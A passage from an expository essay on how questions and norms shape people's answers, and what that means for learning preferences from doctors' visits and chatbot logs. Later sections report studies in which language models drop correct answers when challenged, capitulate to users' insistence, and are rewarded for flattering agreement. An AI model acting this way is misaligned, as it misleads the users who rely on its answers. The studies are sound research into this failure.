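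Looking down moved the average by less than one step, to just on the "no" side of the middle. This seems about right. If we combine the English gaze figures that Pekarek Doehler and colleagues cite with the refusal rate in Kendrick and Torreira's calls, we estimate that a glance away raises the chance of a refusal from 37% to about 55%. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different kinds of question and different settings.

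The smile had a much larger effect, but the experiment may exaggerate it. Each viewer saw more than 200 films in which the face was the most obvious thing that changed, and had to guess an answer every time. The animated women also never replied, so Emmendorfer and Holler measured what viewers expected, not how often they were right. A guest may well smile while preparing to refuse, because refusing is awkward.

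A listener's facial expression can prompt a speaker to reword a question, as the silence did after the question about the cook. In Emmendorfer and Holler's example, someone invites a friend to a party, sees signs of a coming refusal, and says that the friend is probably too busy. An assistant that noticed reluctance could make refusing easier in the same way, but a "yes" would then mean that the user is refusing.

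### One word in a doctor's question

About 40% of patients who see a family doctor about an acute problem have more than one concern, and they often leave without mentioning them all. Textbooks advise doctors to ask whether there is "anything else". But "any" tends to go with negative statements, as in "I don't have any pain", whereas people say "I have some pain". Illingworth, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *When the syntactic bootstrap breaks* that some children even think "any" means "no". A question containing "any" might therefore encourage the answer "no".

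Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, put this to the test with 20 family doctors, half of them in Los Angeles County and half in a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then assigned the doctors at random to one of two questions, which they were to ask once a patient had explained the main problem:

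- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"

The doctors watched a short training video and used their question with about seven more patients each. Before the visit, every patient listed their concerns on a form. The researchers filmed the visits and counted a listed concern as unmet if the doctor and patient never dealt with it. The list makes this trial very useful for value learning because, although it is itself an answer to a question, the doctor's wording could not affect it.

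*Changing one word in a question from the doctor …*, a summary of the trial, reports that among patients with several concerns who had an ordinary visit, 37% left with an unmet concern that wasn't trivial. Doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether there was more to discuss.

| | "Something else" | "Anything else" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with more than one listed concern who said yes | 90.3% | 53.1% |
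| Unmet concerns, compared with usual visits | 78% fewer | No significant difference (p = 0.122) |

(The exact percentages in the first row come from InSight+'s *Managing multiple patient concerns in a GP consultation*.)

In the trial, the odds ratio for "something else" was 0.154. This lowers a starting rate of 37% to about 8%, which is the 78% reduction. Neither question made visits detectably longer.

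The extra yeses to "something else" seem to have come from patients who did have something to add. Heritage and colleagues found no effect of either question on concerns that weren't on patients' lists. If "something else" had pressed patients to say yes whether or not they had anything to add, they should have started raising more of these unlisted concerns.

The result is based on small samples. The percentages would fit 28 of 31 patients for "something" and 17 of 32 for "anything", and those patients saw only about ten doctors per question. The comparison with usual care was between each doctor's earlier and later visits, so the training video may have contributed to the difference. The 78% figure covers the question as doctors "implemented" it, so it may leave out visits where they forgot to ask. A trial of this size couldn't distinguish asking "anything else" from not asking (p = 0.122),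 but that doesn't show the question is useless.

Heritage and Robinson (2011) write in *'Some' vs 'any' medical worries* that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied this aspect of preferred responses before. Their result is striking, but it needs to be replicated because the question is new.

### A British trial with a different result

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, ran a similar trial with 21 family doctors in southern England and 320 patients. Heritage was one of the researchers. They assigned each doctor at random to carry on as usual or to ask one of these questions:

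- "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?"
- "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?"

The doctors followed the instructions in 86% of visits with "some" and 88% with "any". This time the wording made no visible difference.

| | Usual care | "Some" | "Any" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who left a planned concern unvoiced | 3 of 102 | 4 of 78 | 2 of 74 |
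| Average length of visit | 10.2 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 10.2 minutes |

Very few patients left anything out, whatever the doctor asked. Only nine did so in the whole trial, about 8% of those who had planned to raise more than one concern. In the American trial, the rate was roughly this low only when doctors said "something else". Leydon and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, but a rate of 8% can't fall that far.

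Recordings of 144 visits without either question help explain why. Doctors asked about further concerns at the start of only 7.6% of them, hardly more often than the American doctors did. But in 51% of the visits, patients brought up another issue or mentioned a list without being asked. In 38%, the doctor raised a specific issue, often from the patient's notes. By the end, all but 12.5% of patients had discussed an additional concern in some way.

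The patients also differed. The American trial included only acute problems, while many of the British patients had long-standing ones, and many had booked in advance. Leydon and colleagues add that British patients don't pay for a visit and that the two health systems work differently, which may affect how much patients disclose. Volunteers may also have been unusually good at speaking up. Only about 35% of invited patients took part in Britain, compared with 73% in America, and more than 80% of the participants reported high health literacy.

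The wording of the questions also differed slightly. "Something else" leaves open what the patient might bring up, while "some other concerns" suggests several further items, each serious enough to call a concern. The second phrase also sounds slightly odd in English, which may have distracted patients from the invitation to say more. Neither trial tested the effect of these differences.

The two trials also measured unmet concerns differently. The American researchers checked each patient's list against what happened in the visit. The British researchers compared how many concerns patients had planned to raise with how many they later reported discussing. A patient who planned to discuss a sore knee and poor sleep, but reported discussing the knee and her blood pressure, would count as having raised everything. Because doctors so often introduced topics of their own, the British method could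 have hidden some unmet concerns.

The British result therefore doesn't refute the American one. Leydon and colleagues designed their study to test whether a full trial was practical, and they reported only descriptive statistics. In the "some" group, 71% of patients had booked on the day, compared with 40% under usual care, so the groups weren't well matched in every respect. Wording may matter most when patients are waiting for permission to speak, and hardly at all when they speak up anyway, which would fit both trials. Testing this would require a larger trial in a place where many concerns go unvoiced, with the same questions and a separate group of doctors who ask neither.

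Other features of a question may matter as much as "some" or "any". In *Agenda-Setting Revisited* (2016), Robinson, Tate and Heritage examined 407 American medical visits and found that doctors asked about additional concerns in only 32% of them. Asking for "concerns" brought up more new topics than asking for "questions", and asking early worked better than asking late. "Any other concerns?" is therefore the more successful type of question, even though it contains "any". The doctors chose what to ask and when, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a trial. Still, it supports InSight+'s caution that focusing on one word may distract from the problem of unmet concerns.

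### Reading an answer with its question

Suppose a learner knows that 40% of patients have a second concern and hears a patient say no. Suppose also that patients without a second concern always say no, and that the others answer as they did in the American trial.

| Doctor's question | Patients with a second concern who say no | Chance of a second concern after a no |
|---|---|---|
| "Something else?" | 9.7% | 6% |
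| "Anything else?" | 46.9% | 24% |

A patient who says no to "anything else" is four times as likely to have more to say as one who says no to the other question. The no is still evidence, since it lowers that chance from 40% to 24%, but it would be a mistake to record that the patient had nothing more to say. In the British surgeries, a no would probably be more reliable, because patients with something to add had often added it already.

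Under a noisily rational model that ignored the question, this difference would imply a difference in what patients want. With β = 1, a 90.3% rate of saying yes implies that patients value raising a second concern 2.2 points above keeping quiet, while a 53.1% rate implies a gap of only 0.1. But each doctor's question was chosen at random, so there is no reason to think that one group of patients cared so much less about their other ailments. The model would attribute an effect of the doctors' wording to the patients' preferences.

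The learner can avoid this error by conditioning the speaker model on the preceding turn, as in the formula for reading a yes or a no, if it knows how each question affects the answer. Trials like these can measure that effect, but only for the questions and settings they test. A system like REVOIR, which simulates a user's answers before deciding whether to ask, would also need its simulated users to respond to wording as people do.

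A doctor's wording can affect whether people agree to a plan, as well as whether they mention a worry. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, review a study of children's vaccinations in which parents were more likely to agree when the doctor announced "He needs three shots today" than when the doctor asked whether they were comfortable with that. Doctors may choose the gentler wording for parents who already seem doubtful, as Stivers and Tate point out for treatment recommendations in general. But if the wording itself has an effect, agreement to the announcement is weaker evidence of what a parent wants than agreement to the question, because the announcement leaves less room to refuse.

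People sometimes resist a question that doesn't fit what they have to say. Stivers and Tate describe a parent who, asked whether a boy was coughing "a lot", replied, "Not a lot but it sounds deep." A yes-or-no form would have recorded a no and omitted the deep sound of the cough, which the parent thought important. A diary assistant that asks "Anything else for Saturday?" and accepts only yes or no has the same defect. It could ask earlier, ask what else the user has in mind, and leave the matter open after a bare no.

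Replacing "anything" with "something" everywhere would be riskier. An online shop that asked "Is there something else you'd like?" might well get more yeses from people who hadn't wanted anything else before they saw the question. Patients in the American trial didn't raise more unlisted concerns when doctors asked about "something else", but adding an item to a shopping basket is easier than inventing an ailment for a doctor.

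## What users' replies to chatbots reveal about their preferences

Chatbot users often say what they want without being asked. Someone who gets a long answer may reply "make it shorter", and someone who gets a table may ask for plain text. Replies like these are implicit feedback, which is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that comes from what users say or do next rather than from requested ratings. Researchers have plenty of replies to learn from in two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which hold more than a million conversations.

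Chatbot users have less reason than dinner guests to spare anyone's feelings, which should make their replies easier to interpret. But the logs don't record what users privately wanted, so a learner still has to make assumptions about why they reply.

### The premise

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, state the usual assumption as a formula:

E[R(new answer) − R(old answer) | the user's message contains feedback] > 0

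R is how satisfied this user would be with an answer to their original request. In words, users' interventions are, on average, attempts to get a response they like better. The formula is slightly stronger, because it holds only if they also succeed on average. It can still hold when there are exceptions, such as a user who corrects a fact or moves on to the next part of a task.

UPSHIFT uses the premise to adapt a language model to one user without retraining it. It records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, during the first answer in a conversation and during an answer that follows feedback, then subtracts the first state from the second. The difference reflects both what the user asked to change and what the conversation was about. Averaging over many conversations should cancel out the topics and leave the changes that the user keeps asking for. UPSHIFT then adds a small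 multiple of this average to the model's internal state whenever it answers that user.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model that had read a real person's public LinkedIn profile. After 60 conversations per user, another language model given the same profile compared answers on new topics. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. With the best settings, the rating rose from 1,364 to 1,605 for the smaller of two models and from 1,342 to 1,592 for the larger. A gap that size means winning about 80% of comparisons.

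Most of the gain of roughly 240 points probably came from changes that nearly all the simulated users wanted, rather than from personalisation. In a check on five users, steering with a user's own average beat steering with someone else's by only 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger. Because language models played both the users and the judge, the test can't show that real people's interventions satisfy the premise.

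### Learning with hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on replies from real people. In one of their examples, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for only yes or no. The method now shows the same model this objection in advance, as a hint, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer:

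score of a word = log [P(word | conversation, user's next message) / P(word | conversation)]

If the user's objection cuts a word's probability from 20% to 2%, the word scores log(0.1), or −2.3. Training makes words with negative scores less likely and words with positive scores more likely. When a user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after requesting an email, the scores stay close to zero and training barely changes the model. The method therefore doesn't need a separate program to decide which replies contain feedback.

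The main experiment used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated it with 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
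| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from ordinary conversations with no ratings. Copying the logged answers, which older OpenAI models had written, doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate those answers, its helpfulness score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

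In further tests with simulated users, a model adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. After only 50 replies, it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also interpret the method as reward maximisation. They assume that the user is noisily rational, choosing a reply o to an answer y with probability proportional to p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)), where x is the conversation so far. They also assume that the model updates on the reply by Bayes' rule. The average score of a whole answer is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the user's average reward and Z is a normalising term. A higher score suggests a higher reward but doesn't guarantee it, because Z also varies from answer to answer.

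The paper calls these assumptions idealised, but the second one conflicts with how the method works. Suppose the model gives a long answer half the time and a short one half the time, and users object to 80% of the long answers and 5% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the probability that the answer was long from 50% to 94%. The long answer would then get a positive score, and training would encourage it. The real method discourages it, because the prompt tells the model to use the user's message as guidance. Its success shows that language models can infer what to change from a user's message, and it would work just as well if users complained out of habit.

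### What the replies leave out

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) offers a rough check on UPSHIFT's premise in real conversations. The study used a reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings, to compare the answers before and after a complaint. When the reward model was given the complaint, it scored the later answer higher 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. This supports the premise, though only weakly in LMSYS, where less capable models wrote many of the answers.

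Given only the original request, the reward model scored the later LMSYS answer higher just 25% of the time. Including the complaint makes the comparison fairer, because it helps show what the user had wanted all along. But the difference matters for training, because a model has to answer its next user before that user has complained.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the request, and in the other they also gave it the original answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

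| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

("Shown" and "hidden" describe what GPT-4o-mini saw when it wrote the training answers.)

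Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a graph and then complains that the y-axis has no label. The training example pairs the original request with a labelled graph, so the model learns to add things users may want but didn't ask for. This is useful when a request is vague, but it may make the model follow a detailed request less closely.

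Complaints weren't a good guide to which requests to train on, either. On WildBench, models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did slightly better than those trained on new answers to requests that had drawn complaints.

Even finding the feedback in users' replies is difficult. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and found that more than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. The researchers also found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and noticed that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests that it should have refused. These users probably did like the answers, so a learner could infer their preferences correctly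 and still learn something that its developers wouldn't want it to act on.

### Liking an answer and reacting to it

Most satisfied users say nothing about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction as the product of two things:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is inclined to react and 0 if not. Y is the logged reaction, for example whether the user copied the answer. A copy means that the user liked the answer, but no copy could mean that they disliked it, weren't inclined to react, or both.

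The answers that users react to aren't a fair sample of the answers they like, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and 60% of replies in casual chat. They copy half of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the chat replies they like, so they copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all chat replies. A learner that treated every uncopied answer as disliked would wrongly conclude that the factual answers were ten times as popular. Users actually liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied chat replies.

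Wang and colleagues propose a system, ImplicitRM, that estimates both users' liking for an answer and their tendency to react, then uses both to judge how likely it is that a user liked an answer they didn't copy. They tested it on three sets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings by simulating which users would react. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a learner that treated silence as dislike.

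They also proved that the method is unbiased if it correctly estimates who liked what and who was inclined to react. But a copying rate of 3% is equally consistent with users liking 60% of answers and copying 5% of those, or liking 3% and copying all of those. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity between what a person wants and how they choose. Here too, the learner needs some assumption beyond the log, such as that similar answers draw similar reactions. A second assumption, that users react only to answers they like, is reasonable for copying but less so for saying "thank you".

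Dissatisfied users have more reason to write back, since a complaint may get them a better answer. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that users express dissatisfaction in about 12% of WildFeedback conversations and satisfaction in only 5%. Most conversations contain neither, so these figures don't show that unhappy users outnumber happy ones. Floyd and colleagues found that people rarely thank each other for small favours, so there is little reason to expect them to thank a chatbot each time it helps.

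DRIFT learns from users' dissatisfaction and largely ignores their praise. When a user complains about an answer, DRIFT gives the current model the complaint and has it write a new answer. It then trains the model to favour the new answer over the old one, and the cycle repeats. On WildBench, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 58.4. An older method called SPIN, which trained the model to imitate answers that had satisfied users, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9.

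The comparison suggests that complaints are safer to learn from than praise. But older models wrote the logged answers, so a newer model may improve by moving away from them and get worse by imitating them, whatever the users thought. The judges' bias towards long answers also inflated some of the gains. On AlpacaEval, DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate by nine points, but by only three after a correction for length. GPT-4 labelled the users' satisfaction and dissatisfaction, so any complaints it missed or misread would also affect the training.

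### Politeness towards a machine

In *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) analysed 58 conversations with GPT-3.5 as sequences of turns. Forty-five people from outside computing and AI contributed them. Many of the conversations opened and closed with greetings. Users thanked the chatbot for its help, and some told it "no worries" when it apologised. In 13 conversations, users asked a preliminary question before making a request, such as "Do you know anything about knitting?", much as a host checks that a friend is free before inviting them.

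These habits can mislead a learner. One user, looking for a word for a quiet, nervous sound, reworded the request five times without success and ended the conversation with "ah well. thank you". A learner that counted thanks as approval would record a success. Other users asked questions they could already answer, to see what the chatbot could do. After it failed to report the traffic on a motorway, one asked it for the Spanish for "hello". That user was probably testing the chatbot, not trying to learn Spanish or to improve the previous answer as UPSHIFT's premise would suggest.

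Even a sincere request for a change may not reveal a lasting preference. One freelancer, writing to a client about a higher day rate, repeatedly asked for the email to be shorter and less formal. The same person might want a contract to be long and formal. UPSHIFT's averaging should help, but only if the freelancer's other conversations cover enough different tasks.

Complaints to the chatbot could be much blunter than refusals between friends. One user wrote that an answer was "far longer than it needs to be", without the delay, appreciation or excuses in Bea's refusal of coffee. Others softened their complaints, as in "No no, sorry I meant the list of numbers". So users are polite to machines, but not consistently, and a blunt complaint is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a polite "thank you".

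The setting also matters. Okada examined 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare language models. Only two contained a greeting, and users typically didn't thank the chatbot. These conversations averaged 2.4 turns, compared with 10.4 in the first group. The first group included some of Okada's friends, relatives and colleagues, and everyone in it knew that Okada would read what they wrote, so some of their politeness may have been for Okada's benefit.

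It is harder to tell whether people also go along with a chatbot because they feel they should, as a guest might with a host. Users can leave without replying, which hides their opinion. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback end after a single answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to discard them because there was no reply to learn from. Some of those users had what they needed, and others may have given up.

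The chatbot's own compliance is easier to see. When a user asked why it had written "coriander leaves" instead of "cilantro", it apologised and said either word was fine. Okada found that it accepted every such correction without argument, whereas people online often argue at length over what a word means.

### How models respond to a challenge

Accepting a correction is good when the correction is right. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this form of repair with about 5,100 maths questions, roughly half of which had no answer. After each reply, a script challenged the model in one of three ways. It asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested that the answer should be 36, which was always wrong. The table shows what happened on the questions that did have an answer:

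| Model | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B distilled version | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

(Ranges cover the three kinds of challenge.)

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers, but 95% of its initial answers were right, so it abandoned far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The correction rates are less certain than the rates for keeping right answers because the best models made few mistakes. Claude, for example, had only about 50 wrong answers to correct.

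When a user asks "Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer, the change therefore doesn't show whether the new answer is better. This also affects learning from logs, because UPSHIFT's formula assumes that answers improve on average after feedback, and whether they do depends on the model as well as the user.

The questions with no answer gave the models a reason to start repair themselves, by pointing out that information was missing. Every model answered more than half of these questions anyway. The models were also easier to mislead on them. Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of these questions after the script suggested that number. Only GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggestion.

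### Rewarding the end of displeasure

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that learning from users' satisfaction teaches models to give in. They call a change of position principled if new evidence or a new argument justifies it, and capitulation if the model is only responding to the user's insistence. When a user dislikes something a model has said, the reply that pleases them most is often a retraction. If users' reactions determine the reward, training will favour retracting whether or not the user gave a reason.

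Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and users object, without giving a reason, to 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An objection is then strong evidence of a mistake, since it raises the chance of one from 5% to 39%. Suppose also that giving in ends the user's displeasure 90% of the time, while politely standing firm ends it 40% of the time. A model rewarded for ending displeasure will then learn to give in to every objection, even though 61% of the answers it abandons are right.

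Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o on 100 of them. In one conversation, a user plans to put their whole emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. Whatever the model says, the user insists that it agree but offers no new evidence.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Share of revisions judged to be capitulation | 49% | 62% |
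| Share of revisions judged to be principled | 18% | 11% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's view was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be an improvement. Coders also had to count a revision as capitulation when its basis was unclear, which pushes the capitulation rate up, although the paper calls that rate a lower bound. And users rarely demand agreement as openly as these did, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues call the test a stress test.

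The maths study included the same two models, and both kept at least 98% of their right answers, so they don't give in to every challenge. The difference could come from the stronger pressure in the second study, but the subject seems to matter too. In that study, both models handled pressure best on factual questions and worst on personal relationships. Claude likewise kept its answers to maths questions that had a solution, but often adopted the suggested 36 when there was none. Developers can reward a model for a correct sum whatever the user says about it, but nobody can check in the same way whether someone should leave their partner. Models are therefore most likely to give in on the questions where a value learner most needs to know what the user thinks, and a model that agrees with everything gives the user little reason to explain their views.

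Neither study shows that rewards caused this behaviour, because neither compared models before and after training. To make that link, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people and reward models sometimes favour well-written agreement over a correct answer. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, in which whether training increases or decreases agreement depends roughly on whether answers that endorse the user's belief receive more reward on average than answers that don't. The 2025 experiments by Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting model matters too.

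The dependence on an average also suggests a remedy. If agreement earns too much reward, developers can subtract a penalty large enough to remove the advantage. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend starting with such a correction, then rewarding models for changing their answers only when they have new evidence or a new argument. These recommendations weaken their claim that there is no straightforward way to train against capitulation. A reward model that scores a reply in context can base its score partly on whether the user gave a reason. The problem is that it learns from judgements that record only how pleased someone was.

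Users' replies can also discourage flattery. One simulated user in the study by Kleine Buening and colleagues disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. But the same method would treat "Just confirm I should do this" as a hint to confirm. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to push a model towards bad behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt with the model's instructions for using the user's reply.

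Better rewards would also carry risks. A model rewarded for standing firm might not revise its answer when the user is right, and one rewarded for mentioning other views might add "some people disagree" to everything. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore advise against training directly on their own measure, and recommend tests in which the user supplies decisive new evidence and the model should revise its answer. Someone building such tests must decide what counts as a good reason. That is fairly easy for an arithmetic problem, but in the pressure study, three coders who judged the basis of each revision agreed too little at first, and the researchers had to tighten the rules before they could use the results.

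## Whether conversational norms can be written as rewards

Formal pragmatics models speakers as maximising rewards, whereas conversation analysts explain talk by norms. If a guest says "yeah, sure" partly because a yes was expected, a value learner needs a model that includes both rewards and norms. Modellers can treat a norm as a limit on what the guest can say, as a penalty for saying the wrong thing, or as the outcome of a game played by a whole community. A more radical proposal is to drop rewards and explain the guest's answer by norms alone.

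### A limit on what people can say

We can model the norm that guests accept invitations by removing "no" from the guest's options. This fits a guest whose host invites them in front of the whole office, but it would also fit a guest who never thinks of refusing.

A guest who has no way to refuse an invitation will accept it even if they expect to hate the evening. People generally can refuse, since the callers that Kendrick and Torreira studied turned down more than a third of what others proposed to them. Particular ways of refusing might still be unavailable. Only six of the 90 refusals that Rossi and colleagues found were a bare "no", so perhaps a bare "no" doesn't come to mind for most people, although six people did say it.

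### A cost for breaking the norm

If breaking the norm carries a penalty, people will break it when keeping it would be worse. The guest who valued the evening at −1 and a refusal at −3 was an example. The table shows how often such a guest would accept invitations to better and worse evenings, with β = 1 and staying in valued at 0.

| What the evening is worth | No norm | Refusing has a cost of 3 | Refusing is impossible |
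|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 88% | 100% |
| −3 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| −5 | 1% | 12% | 100% |

A large penalty for refusing an invitation and a strict ban on refusing lead to much the same behaviour when the invitation is only mildly unwelcome. As the evening gets worse, a guest facing the penalty becomes more likely to refuse, while a guest under the ban still has to accept. A yes is therefore no evidence of what the guest wants if refusing is impossible, but if refusing carries a penalty of 3, a yes is evidence that the evening probably isn't much worse than −3.

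A single penalty for refusing leaves out accountability. Most people who refuse give a reason, which makes the refusal less offensive. The modeller can give each kind of refusal its own penalty. If the evening is worth −1 to the guest, a refusal with an excuse −1.5 and a flat "no" −3, the guest accepts 57% of the time, makes an excuse 35% and flatly refuses 8%.

These numbers reproduce the practice, but the model doesn't explain why an excuse should halve the penalty, or why the same words offend in one place and not in another.

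### Where the cost comes from

Goodwin and Heritage's remarks on "no fault" excuses suggest an explanation. An excuse protects the guest from the conclusion the host might otherwise draw from a refusal, and the right conclusion depends on how other people refuse.

In each of two hypothetical towns, 10% of the guests who refuse an invitation dislike the host, and these guests always refuse flatly, without an excuse. In the first town, guests who like the host give an excuse 95% of the time when they refuse, so a host who hears a flat "no" should be 69% sure that the guest dislikes them. In the second town, guests who like the host refuse flatly 95% of the time, so a flat "no" leaves the chance of dislike at about 10%.

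Now suppose that a guest who likes the host would lose 5 points if the host were certain that the guest disliked them, and that making an excuse takes effort worth 1 point. In the first town, a flat refusal loses the guest about 3.4 points on average, so it is better to make an excuse. In the second, it loses the guest only about 0.5 points, so it is better to refuse flatly. Guests in each town therefore have a reason to do what everyone else there does, which sustains both customs. This equilibrium is like the one in which leaving a spoon in the bowl means the guest wants more food, although Lewis's players shared all their interests and these guests and hosts do not.

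On this account, how much a guest minds seeming rude depends on the town the guest is in. A learner that measured this in the first town and applied it in the second would infer strong dislike from people's flat refusals, when they simply had no reason to make an excuse.

The equilibrium account still requires someone to choose the rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* objects that modellers have to reduce much of social life to a few numbers, that the evidence rarely settles what those numbers should be, and that small changes in their order can transform the result. For example, if making an excuse took 4 points of effort instead of 1, guests in the first of the two towns would do better to refuse flatly, and the custom would collapse.

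### Norms without rewards

The same paper, which Joel Leibo and colleagues published in March 2026, proposes to do without such numbers. It models people as if each had a large language model in the brain, already trained on the language and habits of their culture. In this model, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They decide what to do by, in effect, answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

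In one of its examples, Alice is hungry, sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she likes apples. A language model given these facts and asked what Alice does next will probably say she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the model will probably say she eats the banana. Both her liking for apples and Bob's request affect what she does, but the model contains no number for how much she values either. Similarly, a guest might say "yeah, sure" because a friend is asking, the guest is someone who turns up for friends, and such people say yes.

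The theory defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. To test whether someone's behaviour is conventional, we could imagine replacing their memories of people doing one thing with memories of people doing another, and ask whether they would switch. A norm is behaviour encouraged by a widely shared convention of approval or disapproval. Equilibrium theories treat disapproval as a penalty that changes the payoffs, whereas this theory treats it as information that affects bystanders as well as its target. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately doesn't punish the prime minister, who will never hear of it, but it does influence what the friend expects of prime ministers.

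Rational choice then becomes one more learned practice. People in some professions learn to list their options, estimate the consequences and choose the one with the highest expected value, and their colleagues criticise them if they don't. Journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Skilled people elsewhere work differently. The paper cites a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, although their bows provide most of the meat in their diet. Most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that their elders had taught them.

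The argument for preferring pattern completion is that it explains the same facts more simply. Theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function, which the modeller has to supply. Pattern completion needs only one mechanism. It can imitate a maximiser when the situation calls for one, because a network trained on enough business writing will complete "the goal is to maximise profits" with profitable actions. People may still respond to incentives, but the paper denies that explaining this requires a reward.

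But a theory with one mechanism can still make many assumptions. A network that has absorbed a culture contains a vast number of learned values, and the modeller also chooses the person's memories and the questions they ask themselves. The modeller can explain a guest's flat refusal by adding a memory that the guest is blunt, or an acceptance by adding a memory that friends come first. Used this way, pattern completion can fit any answer. The success of language models doesn't settle whether people complete patterns or maximise rewards, because a network trained on the words of reward maximisers would also learn to complete their patterns.

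The theory is mainly about how people behave with strangers, and it leaves open that other theories may be more useful for friends, families and colleagues. In a longer earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), what is appropriate between friends depends on their shared history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner. An invitation for Saturday is at least partly a matter between people who know each other.

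### Whether everything maximises something

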